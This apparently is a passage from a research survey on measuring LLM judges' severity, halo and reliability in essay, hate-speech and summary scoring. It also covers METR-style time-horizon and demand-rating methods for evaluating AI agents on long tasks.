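In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured these effects in a preregistered study of 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. The main set was 977 practice essays for Brazil's ENEM exam, which are scored on five criteria for a total of 0 to 1,000. Another 1,400 essays came from ASAP, a collection of English school essays each scored by two trained human raters. Every judge scored every essay at least three times, except for one model that became unavailable before the English part. Such a complete set of scores, which is hardly ever possible with human raters, allowed Sunkavalli to check the rater model's results against simple averages.

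The AI judges differed widely in severity. On the ENEM essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them, a spread of 219 points. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and little is known about who gave them. They are therefore an uncertain baseline, but the spread between the models doesn't depend on it. On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient AI judge was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained people differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of 11 AI judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but the AI judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much by standard deviation.

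Judges are usually chosen by how well their scores correlate with human scores. That method would miss this, because correlation doesn't change when a judge subtracts the same number of points from every essay. All 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a language model whose overall severity on school writing was close to a human expert's, so not every AI judge is harsh. In Sunkavalli's study, severity also depended on the instructions. Asking for one overall score instead of five sub-scores shifted some judges' severity by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores, on the same essays. When the instructions were reworded, the ranking of judges by severity stayed almost the same in Portuguese (Kendall's τ = 0.89) but changed more in English (τ = 0.56). Anyone who corrects for severity therefore needs to estimate it with the same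 instructions and kind of essay as the scores being corrected.

### How much correction helps

In an exploratory analysis, Sunkavalli tested correcting each judge's scores by subtracting its average offset from human scores. The typical error on new ENEM essays was 191 points without the correction, 160 when the offset was estimated from 100 human-scored essays, and 167 when it was estimated from ten. Most of the error remained because the judges and the human scores disagreed about individual essays, and some of that disagreement is presumably noise in the human scores.

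The effect on pass-or-fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under the human scores but failed under those from Amazon's Nova Lite. Correction cut that share to 10%, but 16% of essays now passed when they should have failed, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong.

A constant offset may also be the wrong correction. On two of the four English essay sets, the AI judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, relative to people. Another set showed no such pattern, and the last showed the reverse. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by one human rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's, so that an unusually high or low human score couldn't create the pattern by itself.

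Severity can change again when a provider updates a model. The table shows the change in average score on the ENEM essays, where a positive number means the newer model was more lenient:

| Update | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms would see its pupils' average drop by 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed. Sunkavalli had predicted that such shifts would leave agreement with the human scores unchanged, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five updates. Having both versions score the same 20 essays would usually reveal any shift in the table except the 19-point one, which would take about 100 essays.

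### Is halo worse in AI judges?

The audit's result on halo reversed when Sunkavalli changed the comparison. The preregistered analysis compared AI judges on the Brazilian essays with people on the English ones, and the AI judges seemed to show more halo. Sunkavalli then collected AI scores on two English sets for the same criteria the people had used, and fitted each set's human and AI scores together:

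| Average correlation between residuals | AI judges | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On either set, no AI judge showed more halo than the human rater with the higher value. But the human raters' values had been between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted their scores without the AI judges'. The measure depends too much on who else is in the analysis to settle the question, and Sunkavalli leaves it open. Halo seems easier to reduce than to compare. When six of the cheaper models scored each criterion in a separate request, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

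The judges' infit values, from 0.11 to 0.78, are another sign that the sub-scores overlap. The many-facet model treats an essay's five sub-scores as separate pieces of evidence. If the sub-scores mostly repeat one impression, they agree more closely than the model predicts, and infit falls. Low infit here doesn't mean the judges were unusually accurate.

### Generalisability theory

Generalisability theory starts from the same scores but asks how much of their variation comes from the work, the judge and the occasion. It splits each score into parts:

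$$\text{score} = \text{average} + \text{work} + \text{judge} + (\text{work} \times \text{judge}) + \text{occasion}$$

The "judge" part is severity. "Work × judge" is a judge's stable reaction to a particular piece, such as a dislike of one essay's argument. "Occasion" is the variation when the same judge scores the same piece again, plus any leftover variation. The many-facet model estimates each judge's severity on a logit scale. Generalisability theory works with the raw scores and is more useful for deciding how many judges and repetitions to use.

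For the ENEM essays, Sunkavalli's estimates come to roughly this:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essay and its topic | 60% |
| Judge's severity | 17% |
| Judge's reaction to particular essays or topics | 15% |
| Repeated scoring by the same judge | 8% |

If we treat the 12 models as a random sample of possible judges, a single score has a dependability of 0.60, because 60% of its variance comes from the essay. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge reduces only the variance in the last row, so it can't raise dependability above 0.65. Averaging one score from each of five judges divides the variance in the last three rows by five, which raises dependability to 0.88.

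Sunkavalli also calculated a narrower measure of dependability that counts only variation between repetitions as error. By that measure, nine of the judges reached 0.80 with one score and the other three with two. A report that an AI judge is "reliable" may therefore mean only that it gives the same essay a similar score twice. In the preregistered accuracy test, the best AI judge's scores were further from the human scores than a second trained person's were on three of the four English sets.

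### AI raters on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied the many-facet model to hate speech in *Rating the Raters*. They used 50,070 social media comments for which 11,143 people had answered ten questions per comment, from how negative it was to whether it called for genocide. They estimated each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty from the human answers alone, then held those values constant while estimating the severity of nine language models on 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations.

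In this study, a severe rater is reluctant to choose the more hateful answer. All nine models were less severe than the median person, with severity scores from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Compared with a rater who scores zero, GPT-5.4 had 1.2 times the odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers, and Llama had 3.6 times the odds. Across a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52), which generally put them closer to people.

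A single severity estimate for each model hides differences between the questions. The models were especially ready to call a comment hate speech, but they tended to be more reluctant than their overall severity implied to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of both people and models called it violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of models called it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the most serious questions more literally.

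Asking the genocide question first made four of the nine models significantly more reluctant to choose hateful answers. These four had the lowest scores on a general capability index.

The models agreed closely with each other even on questions where the answer scale worked badly. On the violence question, for example, the thresholds between the five answers were out of order, so some of the middle answers weren't the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. The collection's creators had already found similar problems with human raters and merged answers to some questions, including the one on genocide. High agreement between raters therefore doesn't prove that they use a scale as its designers intended.

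### What stays hard to judge

Once severity is removed, we can test for difficulty concordance in judging, meaning whether people and AI judges struggle with the same pieces of work. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles. Eight people had scored each one for coherence, fluency, relevance and factual consistency (whether the article supports the summary). Cong and colleagues had 17 small open-weight models do the same, then fitted separate many-facet models to the human and AI scores. They defined a case's remaining difficulty as the average size of its residuals, which are the gaps between its actual scores and those predicted from quality, severity and criterion.

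The two groups' estimates of how good each summary was correlated at 0.37, but their estimates of how hard each was to judge correlated at only 0.15. When Cong and colleagues compared the three human experts with the seven largest AI judges, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the one for difficulty fell to 0.09.

Residuals from a few judges are noisy, and noise lowers correlations. As with κ, the best benchmark would be how well two groups of people agree with each other about which cases are hard. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the differences between criteria. The table shows the share of cases that were harder than the median for each group:

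| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 51% | 75% |
| Coherence | 57% | 35% |
| Relevance | 43% | 42% |
| Fluency | 49% | 49% |

The AI judges had more trouble checking a summary against its source than applying other criteria, while people had the most trouble judging coherence. The largest AI judge had only 14 billion parameters, so frontier models may do better at checking facts.

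A meta-analysis of short-answer scoring also suggests that different scoring tasks are hard for people and for AI. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored pupils' answers to the same ten questions. The outcome measure was quadratic weighted kappa, a version of κ for graded scores that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

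Questions that people scored less consistently were not reliably harder for the models. The estimated effect of human-human agreement on human-AI agreement was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.28. Inconsistent human scores are harder for any judge to match, so one would expect a positive effect even if people and AI struggled with different answers. With only ten questions, though, the data can't rule out a moderate link. Question type was a better predictor of human-AI agreement, which was lower on questions that depended on understanding a text than on more factual science questions.

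### Correcting human scores

Human judges need the same checks, since their scores often serve as the standard for judging AI. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed ratings that OpenAI collected to compare ways of summarising news articles. Fifteen trained people rated summaries from 19 sources on a seven-point scale. The sources were 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences.

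Some raters were consistently lenient and others consistently severe, and one severe rater also used the middle of the scale unusually often. T5 had the highest average rating of the 17 models. After adjustment for the raters' tendencies, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

The new ranking is less certain than the existence of the rater effects. Many summaries had only one rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the many-facet model separately for each source, because they could not estimate a single model with the source as an extra term. Each fit has its own zero point, so comparing sources requires an assumption about how severe their raters were on average, or how good their summaries were. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the analysis as a proof of concept.

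A judge's severity can change a ranking of writers only if different judges score different writers' work. If every judge scores everything, a severe judge lowers every writer's average by the same amount. So when judges are cheap enough to score everything, as AI judges often are, having them do so is safer than correcting for severity afterward.

### When all the judges are wrong together

Judges that share a bias look consistent. Suppose every judge on a panel gives long essays an extra point. The judges still agree, so their severities are similar and their infit is normal. The many-facet model then gives long essays higher quality estimates, and under generalisability theory the extra variation counts as differences in the quality of the work. Adding judges with the same preference makes these wrong results look more certain.

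In the hate-speech study, for example, when Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the many-facet model to the nine AI raters alone, it could only compare their severities with one another. They needed the scale set by people to see that all nine were more inclined than the median person to choose the more hateful answers.

The same problem affects reliability figures. In the summary study, the AI panel's reliability in distinguishing between summaries was 0.95, compared with 0.86 for the human panel. Much of that gap arises because the AI panel had 17 judges and the human panel had eight. A standard formula predicts that 17 human judges would reach about 0.93. But both panels were reliable enough that random error can't explain why their quality estimates correlated at only 0.37, so they were measuring partly different things.

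The manual for the software that fits many-facet models treats apparent unanimity among judges as a warning sign, and Linacre's *Diagnosing Misfit* lists collusion as a possible cause. AI judges can agree too well without colluding, because similar training can give them the same preferences. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own.

Detecting a bias that the judges share requires evidence from outside the panel. Human scores can provide it, but people have shared preferences too. A more direct test for a specific suspected bias is to change the work in a way that should have a known effect on its score. If padding an essay with repetition raises its score, or adding a false statement to a summary leaves its accuracy score unchanged, the judges are wrong however closely they agree.

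## Applying the measures to long, open-ended tasks

An AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through many steps, may make hundreds of decisions while it builds a program or writes a report, but usually only the finished work is scored. Chess researchers can study decisions one at a time because they have a best move for each position, a measure of how bad each error is, a skill rating for every player, positions that many players face, and millions of recorded human games. Open-ended tasks have none of these, so researchers use substitutes.

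### What replaces the chessboard

Most tests of agents use a scoring program, such as a set of unit tests for software, instead of a best move. The program accepts any solution that passes, so it can handle several good answers, but only in work that a program can check. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI agents, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents' performance dropped substantially when it scored their work as a whole instead of by algorithm. Where no program can do the scoring, researchers need judges, and then have to deal with the judges' severity and shared biases.

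A chess engine scores a bad move by how much it lowers the player's chance of winning. A pass-or-fail test counts every failure equally, so a misplaced comma can count as much as a hopeless design. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to use money as the measure. METR compared what people and AI agents have to spend to get the same improvement in a public contest to train a small language model faster. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain. The method also works only when a single number can measure the outcome, and it puts a dollar value on results rather than on the decisions behind them.

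There is no Elo rating for report writing, so researchers describe people by job and years of experience. These are poor substitutes, because someone with ten years in a job isn't necessarily more skilled than someone with five.

Two agents given the same assignment may diverge after their first web search. From then on, unlike two chess players in the same position, they face different choices, so their decisions aren't comparable. Researchers therefore compare agents on whole tasks, which doesn't show where the work went wrong.

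The shortage of human records is the hardest problem to fix. Each of the original Maia networks learned from 12 million games, while METR typically has about four human attempts per task. If two out of four people succeed, the true human success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

### Human completion time as difficulty

Long tasks get so few human attempts that error rates are nearly useless as a measure of human difficulty, so METR uses the time a skilled person needs. Its main source of tasks is HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). According to *Think Fast* (2026), HCAST has 189 tasks in 78 families, covering software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, or its creator's estimate if nobody succeeded.

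Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, combined 97 HCAST tasks with 7 research problems and 66 tasks that take people only seconds. The shortest tasks include picking out a shell script from four file names (3 seconds), and one of the longer ones is making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours). Agents tried each task about eight times. The researchers then modelled an agent's chance of success as a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, which can be written as:

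$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\!\left(s\,\log_2\frac{h}{t}\right)$$

Here t is the task's length in human time, and h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope s is how much the agent's log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. This is the item response formula with log t in place of item difficulty and a slope for each agent instead of each item.

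Suppose an agent has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. A 1-hour task is two doublings shorter, so the log-odds of success are 1.2 and the chance of success is 77%. On a 16-hour task, the chance is 23%. These hours are how long a person would take, and the agent may finish much sooner.

Completion time and error rate sometimes rank tasks differently by how hard they are for people. If two of ten people solve a problem in an hour and the other eight give up, METR's method gives it a length of 1 hour, the same as a routine job that all ten finish in an hour. This could matter for the longer tasks, where only 286 of the 558 human attempts succeeded.

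### Why the slope matters more than the horizon

The horizon is the figure that most people quote, but it doesn't show whether an agent fails where people struggle. The three invented agents in this table all have a horizon of 4 hours:

| Slope | 15-minute task | 1-hour task | 4-hour task | 16-hour task | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 1 second |
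| 0.6 | 92% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 48 minutes |
| 1.2 | 99% | 92% | 50% | 8% | 1 hour 48 minutes |

The agent with a slope of 0.1 fails almost as often on short tasks as on long ones, so knowing how long a task takes a person barely helps a manager decide whether to assign it. A manager could safely give the agent with a slope of 1.2 most tasks that take a person an hour or less.

The last column gives each agent's 80% horizon. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon depends only on the slope. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies slopes between about 0.5 and 0.7. Unlike the slope of a straight line through error rates, this slope doesn't have to shrink as an agent improves, because a stronger agent can have the same curve shifted toward longer tasks.

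Failures on easy tasks can even lengthen the horizon. In a March note on its own modelling choices, METR (2026) altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. A logistic curve gives failure on a very easy task a probability near zero, so a few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve. The flatter curve then crosses 50% at a longer task length, because there are no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain it. The slope implied by the two horizons was about 0.4 with the real results and 0.65 with the altered ones. Missing easy items, as Model B does, can therefore make a model look more capable on the headline measure.

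The data are too noisy to reveal much about the slopes of individual agents. When METR tested different curves on task families left out of the fit, one common slope for all agents predicted results better than a separate slope for each. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed this on nearly every measure they tried, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Agents may still differ in how closely their failures follow the time tasks take humans, but showing this will require more tasks.

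Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, because they mix easy and hard tasks at each recorded length. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks had no valid measured time and use an expert's estimate instead.

### What human time leaves out

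Human time predicts failure well across METR's full range of tasks, which take people from about a second to 30 hours. In the original study, it explained about 80% of the variation in average success rates. But a relationship can be strong over a range this wide, nearly 17 doublings, and still be weak within parts of it. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated the curve's shape from the data rather than assuming it, the curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

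Tasks of similar length also differ widely in how hard they are for an agent. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, six runs of the same task would all have the same result only 3% of the time. A 50% success rate at a given length mostly reflects a mixture of tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't, so an agent that fails a task will often fail it again.

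The estimates also depend on which people METR times. In a small test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. For a job that takes a maintainer an hour, the formula appears to give the agent with the 4-hour horizon and the slope of 0.6 a 77% chance of success. But a contractor would need 5 to 18 hours for the same job, and for tasks of that length the formula gives 45% to 21%. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's human testers are a small and biased sample and that many of the tasks are unrealistic.

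Company data suggest that the kind of work can matter more than its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That is a drop of about 0.46 logits per doubling, slightly flatter than the slopes METR originally found. But agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code for model-serving systems. This gap of 2.4 logits is as large as the effect of five doublings in human time. Length may explain some of the gap if the coding tasks were also longer.

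Naam argues from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's results greatly overestimate the length of research tasks that AI can complete. OpenAI's two figures imply a horizon of a little over 2 hours in October, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, has a horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks. But the two horizons may be based on how long different kinds of people take. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who already know the code, the difference in speed between maintainers and contractors could account for the whole gap. Settling this would require timing both groups on the same tasks.

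METR's own tasks have also become too easy to measure the strongest models precisely. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 hours to 66. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its 2026 task suite. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models remained weaker on such judgement tasks than on coding, which is a reason not to apply a time horizon measured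 on software tasks to work like report-writing.

### Rating what a task demands

Measuring difficulty by human time reduces everything that makes a task hard to one number. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead uses ADeLe (annotated demand levels), in which language models follow written rubrics to rate the mental abilities and knowledge that a question requires. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that the ratings describe what a fully competent solver would need, on scales that stay the same across benchmarks.

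To predict success, researchers run an AI system on many rated questions and train a statistical model, called an assessor, to relate the system's successes and failures to the ratings. The assessor can be as simple as a logistic regression. Suppose tasks are rated from 0 to 5 on reasoning and on specialist knowledge, and the fitted log-odds of success for some agent are 4 minus the reasoning rating minus half the knowledge rating. A report that must reconcile conflicting evidence might rate 4 on reasoning and 1 on knowledge, which gives a 38% chance of success. A report that mainly requires technical vocabulary might rate 1 on reasoning and 4 on knowledge, which gives 73%. If each report takes a person four hours, a prediction based only on human time would be the same for both.

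Such a prediction is most useful for tasks that no system has tried. An ordinary item response model can't make one, because it estimates an item's difficulty from results on that item. An assessor needs only the ratings, but the relationship it learned may not hold for unfamiliar material. JE-IRT, which also predicts success from a question's text, was much less accurate on benchmarks left out of its training. A fair test of an assessor should likewise leave out whole benchmarks or task families, because holding back a few random questions leaves similar ones in the training data.

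Long tasks are even harder to rate in advance. ADeLe's questions come from public benchmarks, and its rubrics rate the prompt, so the ratings would miss difficulties that appear only during the work. For example, the prompt for a research report may look undemanding, but the agent may then find that its main source is wrong or that two databases define a term differently.

A task's rated demands also don't directly measure how hard people find it. If the rubrics overstate what some tasks require of people, an agent's failures could follow the ratings closely and still include tasks that people find easy. Researchers could check this by having people attempt a sample of the rated tasks and testing whether the same demands predict where people fail.

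### A study of report-writing agents

A study has to be designed to separate a weak agent from an unlucky run or a harsh judge, because none of these substitutes can do so. Suppose researchers write 40 briefs, each asking for a short report based on a supplied set of documents. Three agents each write five reports per brief, 600 in total. People write another 480, four per brief from each of three groups: those with under a year of relevant experience, three to five years, and more than ten. At five hours each, the human reports would take 2,400 hours, about as much as the 2,529 hours of human attempts in METR's original study.

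Three AI judges score every report. Three human judges score overlapping samples without knowing who wrote what, and every judge scores some reports twice. The score that a judge gives to an agent's report then has these parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{average} + \text{agent} + \text{brief} + (\text{agent} \times \text{brief}) + \text{run} + \text{judge} + (\text{judge} \times \text{report}) + \text{leftover}$$

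Each feature of the design separates parts that would otherwise be mixed together:

| Feature | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Every agent writes on every brief | The agent's general level, apart from the difficulty of the briefs |
| Five runs per brief | Stable weaknesses on a brief (agent × brief), apart from variation between runs |
| Several judges per report | Each judge's severity, apart from the quality of the report |
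| Some reports scored twice | A judge's stable reaction to a report, apart from the judge's own inconsistency |
| Three groups of people | Which briefs are hard for people, and how much experience helps on each |

The human groups are needed to tell whether an agent's errors are human-calibrated. Here are invented average scores out of 100 for three of the briefs, after correction for severity:

| Brief | Under 1 year | 3–5 years | Over 10 years | One agent's five runs |
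|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 39, 41, 40, 43, 42 |
| 2 | 74 | 76 | 77 | 44, 47, 45, 43, 46 |
| 3 | 50 | 61 | 72 | 30, 78, 66, 41, 85 |

On brief 1, the agent reliably performs like a beginner. On brief 2, its result is just as stable but unlike that of any human group, since even beginners find this brief easy. On brief 3, it averages 60, close to people with three to five years of experience, but a user can't predict from one run how the next will go.

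Scores alone can't show that the agent and the beginners made the same mistakes on brief 1. The beginners might have trusted a weak source while the agent invented a figure. Annotators would therefore need to label the errors in each report without knowing whether the agent or a beginner wrote it. Researchers could then compare how often each kind of error occurs in each group, much as they would compare which wrong options each group chose in a multiple-choice test.

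People can't start a brief afresh as a model can, so the spread within a human group reflects both lasting differences between people and day-to-day variation in each person's work. Having each person write on several briefs helps separate out their general level, but doesn't show how much their work on one brief would vary if they could repeat it.

If human and agent scores correlated at 0.5 across the 40 briefs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.22 to 0.70. As with benchmark items, adding briefs would narrow this interval more than adding runs.

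### Where the transfer fails

Even a well-designed study can't reproduce everything that chess offers. Two excellent reports on the same brief may be structured differently and emphasise different evidence, so an agent whose good reports vary would look erratic if we compared the texts. Comparing scores avoids this problem as long as the judges agree on what makes a report good. As Lee notes, people may disagree about whether open-ended work was done well, and averaging their scores would then hide a real difference in values.

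If an agent misreads a brief at the start, ten later decisions may be wrong as a result, and it is unclear whether to count one error or eleven. Treating each step of a task as an item would therefore violate the independence that item response models assume. Small risks at each step also add up over a task, as the risk of an illegal move does over a chess game.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines whether success falls with task length in a similarly simple way. If every minute of human time carried the same risk of a fatal error, an agent's 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon (4 hours and 77 minutes, for example). Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long, so a constant risk, identical for all tasks, doesn't fit. Differences between tasks of the same length would widen the gap between the horizons in this way.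 On SWE-bench, Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the number of actions, so the risk may not be constant within a task either.

Researchers can make performance on long tasks easier to compare by saving work partway through. They could give several agents and people the same half-finished report, with a flaw in its second paragraph, and record who notices it. Everyone would then face the same choice, as players do when given the same chess position. But someone has to choose which drafts to save, and an agent working on its own might rarely get into those situations.

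Other methods can't be used yet because the human records they need are lacking. Maia-2 learned how play changes with rating by training on a vast collection of chess games. No comparable collection shows how people at each skill level write reports, and finished documents leave out the searches and abandoned drafts. A model told to write like a second-year analyst may produce something plausible, but researchers would have little evidence of what second-year analysts get wrong.

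METR's 2026 suite included tasks of up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks would continue the same line. If no person has solved a problem, its human completion time is a guess, and there are no human mistakes to compare with an agent's. Researchers can still test whether the agent's results repeat, whether other systems fail on the same problems and, where someone can check the answer, whether it is right. Chess engines reached this point years ago. They are rated by playing one another, and there are no human games at their level to show which mistakes a person that strong would make.
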